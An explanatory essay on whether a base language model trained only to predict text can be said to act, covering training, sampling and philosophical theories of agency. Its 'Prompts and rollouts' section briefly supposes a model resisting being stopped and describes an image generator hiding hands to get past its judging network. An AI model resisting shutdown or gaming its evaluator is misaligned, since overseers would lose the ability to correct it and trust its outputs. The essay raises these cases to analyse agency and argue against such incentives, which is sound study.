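# Can a Language Model Trained Only to Predict Be Said to Act?

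## How a base model is trained and how it generates text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. During training, it predicts text that already exists, such as web pages, books and computer code, and its predictions do not change that text. After training, it writes new text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next and so changes what follows. But the network inside the program performs the same calculation in both cases, which makes it hard to say whether a model that has only learned to predict does anything more than predict when it writes.

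A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes an open model from Swiss public institutions whose text vocabulary has 131,072 entries. The tokens in a model's input at a given moment are its context. For each context, the model outputs a probability distribution over next tokens, which gives every entry in the vocabulary a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model by this ability.

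A neural network computes the probabilities from the context through a long chain of arithmetic, whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes a score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Training searches for good weights, usually by gradient descent. The computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower a measure of error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

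### One training step

Suppose a training file contains the sentence "The ferry left the harbour at dawn", and each word is one token. A half-trained model given the context "The ferry left the" might output the following list. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| dock | 0.40 |
| harbour | 0.20 |
| island | 0.15 |
| port | 0.15 |
| all other tokens together | 0.10 |

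The next token in the file is "harbour". The measure of error, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token:

loss at position t = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t in the file, and the vertical bar means "given". With the natural logarithm, the loss for "harbour" is −log 0.20, about 1.61. A probability of 0.90 would give a loss of only 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.61. The other entries in the list affect the loss only because all the probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability assigned to "dock" is unavailable to "harbour".

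The computer then moves to the next position. The model's most likely token was "dock", but the new context is "The ferry left the harbour" because the file continues with "harbour". The context would be the same even if the model had assigned "dock" a probability of 0.99. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the trainer ignores the model's prediction and supplies the correct history every time, which is called teacher forcing. If the model now assigns a probability of 0.50 to the true next token, "at", the loss there is −log 0.50, or about 0.69, and the average over the two positions is 1.15.

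Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce such averages. At the first position, the slope of the loss with respect to the score for "harbour" is its probability minus 1, which is −0.80. For every other token, the slope is that token's probability, so 0.40 for "dock" and 0.15 for "island". Moving against the slope therefore raises the score for "harbour" and lowers all the others, "dock" most of all. The same weights produce the scores in every other context, so a small correction on one sentence about a ferry changes the predictions for many other sentences. During training, the model's output affects the loss and, through it, the weights, but not the text. The whole text exists before the step begins, so the computer can score all positions of a passage at once instead of waiting for one prediction before making the next.

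Real training repeats this step many times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives full figures for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The smaller model has 7 billion weights and the larger has 32 billion. The main training text runs to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the context at this stage holds up to 8,192 tokens. Training updates the smaller model's weights once every 4 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million times in total.

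Scoring forecasters by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome is an old method. Over many cases, a forecaster gets the lowest average loss by reporting the true frequencies. If "harbour" follows a certain context in 70% of cases and "dock" in 30%, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that exaggerates to 0.90 and 0.10 has an average loss of 0.76, because its loss is much higher when "dock" appears. Training therefore pushes the model to match the text, including its uncertainty.

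Developers still judge base models by their average loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post from November 2026, reports an average loss on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for a recent model. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the true token rose from about 0.37 to about 0.47. OpenAI does not expect a loss of zero to be possible, because some of what comes next in a text cannot be predicted from what came before, and nobody knows how much.

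Teacher forcing can keep a network from learning to plan ahead, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed with a small puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The input describes a star-shaped map on which several separate paths lead outwards from a centre, and the network must write down the path that ends at a given goal. To choose the right path at the centre, it has to look ahead to where each one ends. Every later step is nearly a lookup, because each point along a path has only one neighbour further out, and during training the context always contains the correct previous point. Networks of two different designs learned the lookup but not the first choice, so they failed on new puzzles of the same kind. Training the network to predict several tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings. The result shows that a network can predict the later steps of a plan well without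 having learned to choose the plan, but not how often large models have this problem, because Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the puzzle to expose it.

### Generation

Suppose the same model is now given only the four tokens "The ferry left the". It outputs the same list as before, with "dock" at 0.40 and "harbour" at 0.20, but this time there is no file to compare the list with. Instead, a few lines of ordinary code outside the network choose a token by sampling. The code draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it: below 0.40 is "dock", from 0.40 to 0.60 is "harbour", from 0.60 to 0.75 is "island", and so on down the list. If the number is 0.67, the code appends "island" to the context, and the network's next input is "The ferry left the island".

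For that context the model computes a new list, perhaps with "behind" at 0.35 and "at" at 0.25. Another draw picks "behind", and the code appends it. The sentence is now about leaving an island behind, and every later list of probabilities will depend on that. The loop repeats until a draw produces the token that marks the end of a text or the program reaches a length limit. A second run from the same four words may put the ferry at a dock and continue differently. The weights stay the same throughout, and only the context changes.

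Training and generation differ only slightly in symbols. Let x be a token from the file and x̂ a token the model has generated. Training scores p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Generation draws x̂ₜ from p( · | x̂₁, …, x̂ₜ₋₁), after any opening words the user has supplied. Bachmann and Nagarajan warn that debates about next-token prediction often conflate the two, and that a fault in one need not be a fault in the other.

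A model trained to predict tokens can also generate usable text because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In the ferry example, "harbour at" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and the two losses of 1.61 and 0.69 add up to minus the logarithm of 0.10. So if a model's next-token probabilities exactly matched those of some body of text, sampling one token at a time would produce passages exactly as often as they occur in that text. Actual models don't match it exactly, and the mistakes they make while generating become part of the context for later predictions, whereas in training the context was always correct. *Looking beyond the next token*, a 2025 paper on training methods, uses the established term for this mismatch, exposure bias, and describes how it can lead to a series of further errors.

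The list of probabilities is therefore used in two ways. In training, it is a forecast, and the trainer checks only the probability given to the token that comes next in the file, without drawing a token. In generation, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "dock" has a 40% chance of being chosen. The program then adds the chosen token to the text, whether or not any person would have written it there.

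Whoever runs the model can also change the odds without changing the network. The simplest way is to always take the most likely token, which turns a 40% forecast of "dock" into a certainty. Jurafsky and Martin note that this makes the prose generic and repetitive. Plain sampling can produce strange sentences, because there are so many unlikely tokens that it picks one fairly often. A common compromise is to divide every score by a number, called the temperature, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the textbook's example with a vocabulary of four words, the leading word has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. If 0.44 was a good forecast, raising it to 0.95 makes the forecast worse, but it may still make the generated text better. This alone is reason to distinguish forecasting from generating text.

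### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model that has been through only pretraining, the stage described so far. That stage has become more varied. Ettinger and colleagues follow the main training run with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", which deliberately includes instructions with their answers and written-out reasoning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading coding models go through hundreds of billions of tokens of midtraining on long records of agents at work. A base model from 2026 may therefore have learned from a lot of text about following instructions and completing tasks. When that text is fixed before training starts, the model is still predicting text that its own outputs do not change.

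The assistants that people use in 2026 have had further training, called post-training. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues train the base model further on example conversations, then with reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for its own outputs that pass a check), and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. The resulting model still generates text token by token. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that an assistant is a language model completing the "Assistant" turns of a dialogue. Such systems now also work as agents, using software tools over long periods. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system. The question here is whether a base model acts,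 which is separate from whether a system like that does.

Post-training can also make a model worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two families of base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token of existing text, even when the text consisted of conversations with assistants, and extra training on the same kind of text did not close the gap. On text they generated themselves, they were far more certain than the base models. Their likeliest token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, against well below 0.7 for the base models. An assistant's probabilities are thus a poor guide to what other people's documents contain, while a base model's probabilities are still a forecast of text by any writer.

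## Predictive and determinative behaviour

In the ferry example, the same list of probabilities served first as a forecast of a word in a file and then as the odds for choosing a word in a new text. The first use is predictive behaviour, in which a system gives an output about something that the output does not help determine. The second is determinative behaviour, in which the output determines, or helps determine, what happens next, including what the system observes next.

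To find out which kind an output is, change it from outside, leave everything else alone, and see whether the thing in question changes too. Such a change is an intervention. If an engineer overwrites the half-trained model's list during training, the file still continues with "harbour", so the output was predictive. Now suppose the engineer steps in during generation and makes the code append "dock" where it would have appended "island". The next input becomes "The ferry left the dock", and the rest of the text will probably differ as well. In symbols, let yₜ be the output at position t and let "do" mark an intervention. The output is predictive about the token xₜ if, for any two possible outputs a and b,

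P(xₜ | context, do(yₜ = a)) = P(xₜ | context, do(yₜ = b))

If the two sides differ for some a and b, the output is determinative.

A correlation would be the wrong test, because a good forecast always goes together with the thing it forecasts. Imagine that half the training files mention a ferry that left the harbour, that the other half mention a train that left the station, and that the model always predicts correctly. Anyone who sees only the prediction can tell which word comes next. But someone who has already read the context learns nothing more from the prediction. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure influence in a way that respects this point. They use directed information, which adds up, step by step, what a system's outputs so far reveal about each new observation beyond what its earlier observations already revealed:

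I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Here A stands for outputs and O for observations. When a model reads a fixed text, every term is zero. When it generates text, the single draw after "The ferry left the" contributes about 2.1 bits, if all other tokens are counted together as one.

If the program always picks the most likely token, the output is never uncertain, so the measure is zero for that one model, even though overwriting a token would still change what follows. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem by defining "empowerment" as the maximum over a set of possible agents, and the test by intervention doesn't have the problem at all.

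The definitions don't depend on whether the thing being guessed lies in the past or the future. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a 2021 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, calls the training of GPT-3 "postdiction" because somebody probably wrote the hidden word years earlier, so the answer is already fixed. A traveller who guesses at eight o'clock that the nine o'clock train will arrive early is guessing about something still open, but the guess doesn't affect when the train arrives. GPT-3's guess and the traveller's are both predictive. The practical difference is that a guess about the future can affect the outcome if it gets out, which can't happen with a word already in an archived file.

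An earlier post by Byrnes, *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* (2019), draws nearly the same distinction, between "predicting exogenous inputs" (those that come from outside) and "helping determine those inputs". Language-model training is the first kind, because the documents were downloaded beforehand and their order does not depend on the model's guesses. In Byrnes's example of the second, researchers ask a system to fill in the name of a promising solar cell material, then train it on journal articles about whichever material it names. Filling in the blank is an ordinary prediction task, and it becomes determinative only because the researchers use the answer to choose what the system trains on next.

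In classical pretraining, none of the model's inputs was a product of its earlier outputs. A chess player's inputs are different, because her opponent's latest move is partly a reply to her own earlier ones. The looser statement that a model in pretraining never influences its previous inputs does not capture this difference, because taken literally it is true of everything. The chess player cannot change a move she has already seen either.

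### Prompts and rollouts

In *Simulators*, a 2022 essay about OpenAI's GPT models, the pseudonymous writer janus argued against the idea that GPT is an agent that cares only about predicting text or playing roles. If it were, janus wrote, we should expect GPT to steer towards text that is easy to predict, to improve itself, and to resist anyone who tried to stop it from predicting. But janus expected none of this, because during training GPT never generates text or affects its prompts (the text it receives as input) in any other way, so it has no direct training incentive to control them. Training also contains no rollouts, in which a model produces a stretch of text by reading its own outputs, so nobody scores an output by its consequences. People add the sampling procedure that generates text after training is finished.

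The essay compares this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network learns only from how the second responds to its images. One such network, which drew anime characters, always hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and according to janus, hiding them kept badly drawn ones from reaching the second network. A language model in pretraining can't benefit from anything like this, because its output doesn't affect which word comes next in the file.

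The argument supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that pretraining gives a model no reason to form preferences about the effects of its predictions. janus allowed that such preferences might arise by accident, though they need not be about predicting text. The argument also leaves open whether a base model acts when somebody samples from it. Answering that question requires further premises about what acting is and how training bears on it. janus locates agency in the characters that a model writes, a proposal that needs its own treatment.

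### The argument in full

With those additions, the argument runs as follows.

1. In classical pretraining, all the model's inputs are fixed beforehand.
2. So during that training no output of the model affects a later input.
3. To act, a system must be organised to make a difference through its outputs.
4. A system's training fixes what it is organised to do.

Conclusion: a base model does not act, even when it generates text.

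Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends nearly all of this. Butlin wants to explain why systems trained by reinforcement learning seem to be agents while image classifiers and spam filters do not, and applies the explanation to language models near the end. Butlin argues that base models are not agents because their outputs in training never affect their inputs, so they cannot learn to exploit such effects. Butlin adds that the usual way of running these models makes this harder to see. Once a program feeds each output back in, the ability to choose one word for the sake of later ones would be useful, but that does not mean the model has learned it.

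Premise 1 is stronger than necessary. If a model learned from a live feed of river levels, its inputs would not be fixed beforehand, but premise 2 would still hold as long as no one acted on its outputs. Using a fixed text is the easiest way to guarantee premise 2. Some current training methods use text that models wrote, so premise 2 is not guaranteed for them.

Premise 3 excludes things that merely have effects. Butlin's example is a glacier, which constantly interacts with its surroundings but isn't supposed to achieve anything. The premise states a necessary condition for acting, not a sufficient one, since a heart is also organised to make a difference and nobody thinks hearts act. Theories of agency differ on what else is required.

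The numbered argument leaves one step unstated, namely that training in which outputs make no difference cannot organise a system to make a difference through them. The case for this step is clearest beside a method that does take account of what outputs lead to. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that Butlin discusses, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

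R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that followed, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an action earns nothing at once but leads to a situation worth 10, with γ at 0.9 and a current estimate of 2. The sum is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate rises, and it rises because of where the action led. The loss in pretraining has no counterpart to s′, because the next token is the same whatever the output was.

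Butlin allows that a base model might still learn to look ahead, comparing several possible continuations internally before it assigns probabilities to the next word. This would help the model predict the next word better, much as thinking about how a detective story might end helps a reader guess the next line, but the model would not be trying to bring about any of those continuations.

Premise 4 is the most open to dispute. Butlin holds that an output counts as an action because of the history that explains it. A game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning is therefore still an agent after engineers "freeze" it so that it can no longer learn. By the same reasoning, a base model does not become an agent when someone connects its outputs to its inputs. Butlin objects to the obvious alternative, judging a system only by how it works now, because it makes it hard to distinguish AlexNet,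 an image classifier from 2012, from DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. Neither does much reasoning when it produces an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

That reply works less well for language models, because people wrote much of the training text to get something done. *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 post by Byrnes, describes pretraining as turning observations into behaviour. When the next letter in a file is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. A model that has learned to continue a negotiator's letters may therefore output sentences that win concessions, even though its training never rewarded winning them. Butlin considers a similar case, a system trained to copy the choices of a skilled agent, and denies that it is an agent. The usefulness of the choices explains why the records look as they do, but the learning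 process never responded to that usefulness. This difference in history is real, but it is less clear that it matters for every purpose, since two networks with identical weights would behave identically from then on, whatever their histories.

Those who put less weight on history tend to ask whether a model's outputs feed back into its inputs. *Predictive Minds* (2023) compares language models with living things, which active inference describes as systems that reduce prediction error both by revising their expectations and by acting. It finds that the models of the time lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, and lists reasons why the loop might soon close. A more recent post, *A case for LLMs as self predictors*, treats tokens and their consequences as actions that already close the loop. But its examples come from Gemini, which has had post-training, so they cannot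 show that pretraining alone is enough.

### What outputs change during training

Outputs have one effect during training. They change the weights through the loss, so under the definitions above, the output is determinative about the weights.

The model's output during training remains predictive about the text, because neither the loss nor the weights affect the file. If two copies of a model give quite different outputs at step 1,000, they will have different weights at step 1,001 but will still read the same passage. Similarly, a student who checks guesses against the answers at the back of a book learns from each mistake without changing the book.

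Even if changing its own weights counts as a difference that the model makes, this does not satisfy premise 3, which requires the model to be organised to make that difference. Nothing in the training procedure selects outputs for the updates they cause. Gradient descent does not try out several updates and keep the outputs that led to the best one.

One influence inside the network is easy to confuse with an effect of its outputs. In the usual design, the results of intermediate calculations at one position in a passage are available at later positions, and training adjusts those calculations partly for their usefulness there. In *Simulators*, janus notes this as an exception to the statement that the model learns only to predict the next token. These results can improve the prediction of a word ten places later, but they cannot change which word the passage contains there.

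### Hard cases

A weather forecaster who announces rain does not cause it, so the forecast is predictive about the rain. The same announcement may lead a school to cancel its sports day, and then it is determinative about the sports day. An output is therefore predictive or determinative only in relation to a particular thing. The forecaster also acts, since people normally publish forecasts to inform someone. An agent can thus behave predictively, so premise 2 alone cannot establish that a base model is not an agent.

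Suppose that Anna has studied thousands of games by one grandmaster and is good at guessing the next move. She looks at a position on a screen and types the move she thinks the grandmaster made. She believes the game is an old one, but an assistant is playing her guesses on a real board against a live opponent, and the next position on the screen comes from that board. Her guesses have become determinative, because each one settles a move and shapes the positions she will see later. But she still chooses each move by guessing what the grandmaster would play. When she expects the grandmaster to blunder, she types the blunder, even if she can see a better move. Her guesses also no longer have a right answer to match, because the grandmaster never played this game.

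A base model generating text is in much the same position, since it has no file to match and its outputs determine what comes next. Anna's case shows that an output can have large effects on later inputs without anyone selecting it for those effects, so determinative behaviour alone is not acting in the sense of premise 3. The comparison fails in one respect. If Anna found out about the real board, she might start playing to win, because she has wishes and habits that she did not get from studying the grandmaster's games. If premise 4 is right, a base model has nothing comparable to draw on, except what came in with the text.

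A thermostat's output is determinative but hardly predictive, since "on" is not an estimate of anything. It switches the heating on when the room falls below, say, 19 degrees, which warms the room and raises the next reading. If someone cuts the output wire, the thermostat still switches at 19 degrees but no longer affects the room temperature. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a system has zero empowerment, however capable it is, if its surroundings do not respond to its outputs. The disconnected thermostat's output is no longer determinative and still hardly predictive, so the two kinds of behaviour do not cover every possible output.

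The disconnected thermostat is still organised to control the temperature, because someone designed it to do that, and it would do so again if someone repaired the wire. (Butlin denies that even a working thermostat is an agent, because it never learned anything.) While disconnected, though, it doesn't influence its later inputs. A base model generating text does influence its later inputs but, according to the argument, isn't organised to control anything. Judging organisation by influence on later inputs would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases.

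The most difficult case for premise 4 is an experienced pilot in a disconnected cockpit. A recording of a flight plays on the windscreen, and the pilot moves the controls as the situation seems to require, with no effect on the recording. Nobody would conclude that the pilot can no longer fly, because the movements come from years of real flying. A trainee who has never left this cockpit is different. The trainee learned only by having their hand movements corrected towards those of the pilot who flew each recorded flight. When the trainee first flies a real aircraft, the view through the windscreen depends on the controls for the first time. A base model that begins to generate is in a fairly similar position.

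If premises 3 and 4 are both right, the trainee does not act as a pilot, even if the aircraft lands safely. Many people would find that hard to accept, and would say that someone who lands an aircraft has flown it. They would probably resist partly because the trainee is a person, who wants to survive and has been acting in other ways since infancy. A machine with the same lessons and no other past would be a fairer comparison with a language model. It would probably fly worse than a machine that had practised, because the recordings never showed it the results of its own mistakes. Language models have the same weakness, known as exposure bias. So training without feedback does affect behaviour, as a defender of premise 4 would expect. But more or better recordings could reduce the effect, and it is hard to see how a difference in skill that shrinks with more data could settle whether something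 acts.

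## What counts as acting

According to Premise 3, a system acts only if it is organised to make a difference through its outputs. Whether that is true depends on what acting is, and writers on agency define it very differently. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, which leaves acting itself unexplained. In 2004, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined an agent as any system that starts a change in its surroundings. This definition excludes almost nothing, and they accepted that it puts a person and an earthquake in the same class. A base model that generates text would qualify, because its output changes the context.

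van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that a word which covers earthquakes tells us no more than "cause" or "force". The theories below are all narrower. They disagree about whether a system must influence its own later inputs in order to act, and about whether it must do so now or only at some time in its past.

### Wants and beliefs as causes

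Most philosophers of action start from the causal theory, which Donald Davidson set out in 1963. On this theory, a movement is an action when a want and a belief cause it and give the reason for it. A woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. If the light also warns a burglar outside, she has warned him without meaning to. Warning him is still something she did, because she did it with the same movement that turned on the light, which she meant to do. Barandiaran and Almendros note in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that, on Davidson's view, only events of a special kind, such as reasons, beliefs and desires, cause actions.

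Davidson later pointed out that a want and a belief can cause a movement that the person does not make on purpose. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a second man on his rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. To count as acting, a movement must therefore be caused by the want and the belief in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

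Davidson's theory does not require an agent to influence its own later inputs. A voter who drops a ballot into a box acts, even if the box is lost unopened and nothing she sees afterwards depends on which name she marked. The theory therefore supports only a weak form of premise 3, in which the system must want something and produce its output because it believes the output will help.

For a base model, the question is then whether any state inside the network is a desire. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne University, summarises a 2024 paper in which Butlin sets demanding conditions for a state to count as one. The paper uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man with a mental state that makes him turn on radios, although he sees nothing good in doing so. Butlin concludes that a state can steer behaviour towards a goal without being a desire.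 For Butlin, a desire must also play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make a system's desires fit together. Training to predict the next token might produce practical reasoning as a by-product, but whether it does is an open empirical question. It is harder to see why it would produce desires that fit together, since the training text comes from millions of people who wanted different things.

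If a base model did have wants, they could be at work in training as well as in generation, because the network performs the same calculation in both. But a generated word is harder to count as the network's own action, because a random draw selects it. In the ferry example, the network gave "dock" a higher probability than "island", but the draw picked "island", so whatever inside the network favoured "dock" did not produce the word that appeared. A person who rolls a die to choose a restaurant at least decides to roll it, whereas the operator's code makes the draw for the network. The list of probabilities is a better candidate for the network's own action, and the network outputs the same list in training.

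### Self-maintenance and personal history

Other theories take living things as their model. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde compared existing definitions of agency and arrived at three conditions, which Barandiaran and Almendros restate. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself, and in doing so distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality). Some things must be good for it and others bad because of its need to keep itself going (normativity). And it must be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings, and adjust those interactions according to those norms (interactional asymmetry).

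A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its own parts and the membrane around them, some chemicals feed it while others poison it, and by swimming it changes how much sugar reaches it. A hospital patient kept alive by a nurse fails the asymmetry condition. The care serves the patient's own norms, but the patient is not acting because the nurse is the source of the care.

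This account requires a system to have current influence on its inputs, since a bacterium that could not change how much sugar reached it would have nothing to regulate. A base model in training has no such influence, so it does not qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model generating text fails two conditions and partly fails a third. It fails on individuality because people and machines outside it build and maintain it. It fails on normativity because its loss function comes from outside and it does not risk falling apart when it does badly. It fails only partly on asymmetry. A prompt has to start the model, and the model keeps no memory between outputs apart from the text itself. But feeding its outputs back lets it shape some of what it responds to, especially when engineers add memory and tools.

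The verdict gives the argument against base models less support than it might seem to, because on this account a base model fails for being an ordinary machine, whatever it learned from. A game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning learns entirely from the effects of its moves, but it fails the same two conditions, since it does not build its own parts or set its own norms either.

Van Lier's narrower notion puts more weight on an individual's past. An agent is something that things can be "up to". Whether a cat scratches the couch can be up to the cat, but whether it sheds hair is not. What is up to an agent depends on the kind of thing it is, its surroundings and its personal history. Someone who knows cats in general and this cat in particular can predict roughly, but not exactly, what it will do. Van Lier calls this "indeterminate determinability", a phrase from the philosopher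 Edmund Husserl, and leaves open whether language models have it. Sampling makes them predictable in roughly this way. But training text may not be a personal history, and it is unclear whether a model could decline to respond.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, turn the notion into a threshold. What an agent has learned and achieved, the range of things it can do, and its environment all influence its actions, and its actions change them in turn. An agent also forms new goals while pursuing the ones it began with. Some octopuses have learned that they catch more prey alongside certain fish, and might then set out to find fish before hunting. Single-celled organisms fall short, because how they react depends on their kind and not on what they have been through. So the bacterium, the standard example for Barandiaran and Almendros, is not an agent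 here.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that language models are not yet agents, because developers prepare them as a type of tool for particular jobs, not as individuals. They accept that the characters in one simulated town fit their model of agency inside that town, where extra software stores each character's memories and plans. A base model has much less than this. During training, its outputs affect what it learns but not its environment. During generation, its outputs add to the context, which works as a short history, so two runs from "The ferry left the" soon have different pasts. But each history ends with the run and leaves the weights unchanged.

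### Learning from outcomes

Premises 3 and 4 rely on Butlin's view, which grew out of a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Dretske holds that an output is an action when the system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the surroundings. For example, a bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty, and learns to peck whenever its visual system registers red pellets. From then on the pecking is an action, and the internal state serves as a belief that there are red pellets ahead.

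Butlin shows that Dretske's conditions count too many systems as acting. The image classifier AlexNet meets them because it develops a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation. A base model would also count as acting, even in training, since it learns to raise the probability of "harbour" when an internal pattern correlates with text about ferries. To exclude such cases, Butlin requires that the system produce outputs because they help it do well over a series of exchanges. A system can learn to do this only if its outputs affect its later inputs while it is learning, but the account doesn't require them to do so afterwards.

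Dennett asked why learning should be necessary, when evolution or a designer could set up the same link between surroundings, internal state and behaviour. Butlin replies that without a learning requirement, plants and thermostats would be agents. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that varies with the season and causes the change, but few people would call that change an action. Butlin admits that the learning requirement needs more defence than this. That defence matters for base models because the requirement is much of the case against counting them as agents.

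*Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (Butlin, 2023) distinguishes more than one form of agency. Systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, and those that search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essence of agency is something similar, the ability to model what would result from one's different possible actions. A system could have this ability whatever its history. Butlin allows that a base model might compare several continuations before it assigns probabilities. If it does, its comparisons during training are about how an already written text continues. During generation, they would in effect be about what would follow from each token the program might draw, though the network would still use them only to estimate probabilities.

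Butlin's 2022 paper denies that base models are agents, but according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* the 2024 paper treats chatbots without fine-tuning as a borderline case. The reason is in-context learning, in which a model's outputs change in response to examples or instructions in its context while its weights stay the same. If a model can systematically work out from its context which outputs serve a goal, and produces more of them as a result, it may meet Butlin's criterion. Chatbots tuned by reinforcement learning do meet it, although they are trained on scores for single responses, not whole conversations. The 2024 view gives some reason to doubt premise 4, because in-context learning takes place after training has ended.

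### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed that people can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and wants and does whatever makes sense given them. He called this last method the intentional stance. People can often predict a chess program's next move by asking which move would be best, even though working it out from the circuits would be hopeless. For Dennett, a system that people can predict this way, reliably and in many situations, really does have beliefs and wants.

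This test does not require a system to influence its inputs, or ever to have done so. The pilot in the disconnected cockpit passes, because the easiest way to predict how the pilot's hands will move is still to ask what someone who wants to land safely would do.

The intentional stance is worth taking only when it predicts more than a plainer description would. An observer can easily take it towards a base model in training, by assuming that the model wants to give the true next token a high probability and believes what its training text suggests about ferries. But the observer could predict the same outputs without mentioning wants, by assuming that the model estimates how often each word follows in text like this. The plainer description still works when the model generates text, because the network computes its probabilities in the same way. The case for attributing a want would be stronger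 if the model's probabilities consistently differed from those of real text in one direction, for example towards passages that are easy to predict, but janus gave reasons not to expect that. Readers can often predict generated text well by taking the intentional stance towards whoever is speaking in it, but they are then attributing wants to the characters rather than to the model.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) discuss a related mathematical definition, on which an agent is a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly by naming an objective. They see two problems with it. If the only possible behaviours are "left" and "right", there is hardly anything to shorten. And a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves perfectly for the objective of stopping water, even though it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider.

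### Changing what the outputs cause

Kenton and colleagues therefore ask what a system would do if its actions had different effects. If it would change its policy in response, they count it as an agent. A policy is the rule that takes a system from what it observes to what it does. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of cheese is

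0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenters put the cheese on the right with a probability of only 0.1, which swaps the two figures. A mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start going left. If they also arrange for its choice to have no effect on where it ends up, it has no reason to respond to the cheese at all. This second check shows that the mouse had been choosing for the sake of the result.

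A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The finished policy generally fails because it can no longer change, while its training process passes.

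For a base model together with its training, the test has four steps.

1. Fix the text, the order of the passages and the random weights from which training starts.
2. Imagine two worlds that differ only in what the model's outputs cause. In one, nobody looks at its probabilities during training. In the other, a port's computer reads them and sends a ferry to the dock whenever "dock" gets more than 0.30.
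3. Train the model in each world.
4. Compare the two policies.

Let c stand for what the outputs cause, θₖ for the weights after k steps, xₖ for the text in the next step, L for the loss and η for the size of each adjustment. Every step of training has the form

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ ; xₖ)

where ∇L is the list of slopes that gradient descent uses. The quantity c appears nowhere. Both models start from the same weights and read the same text, so they have the same weights after one step, hence after two, and so on to the end. In the notation used earlier,

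P(θ_final | do(c = c₁)) = P(θ_final | do(c = c₂))

Two real runs may differ slightly because of rounding in the chips, but that difference has nothing to do with ferries. The result is also the same if the two worlds differ only after training, for instance because generated text later steers real ships in only one of them.

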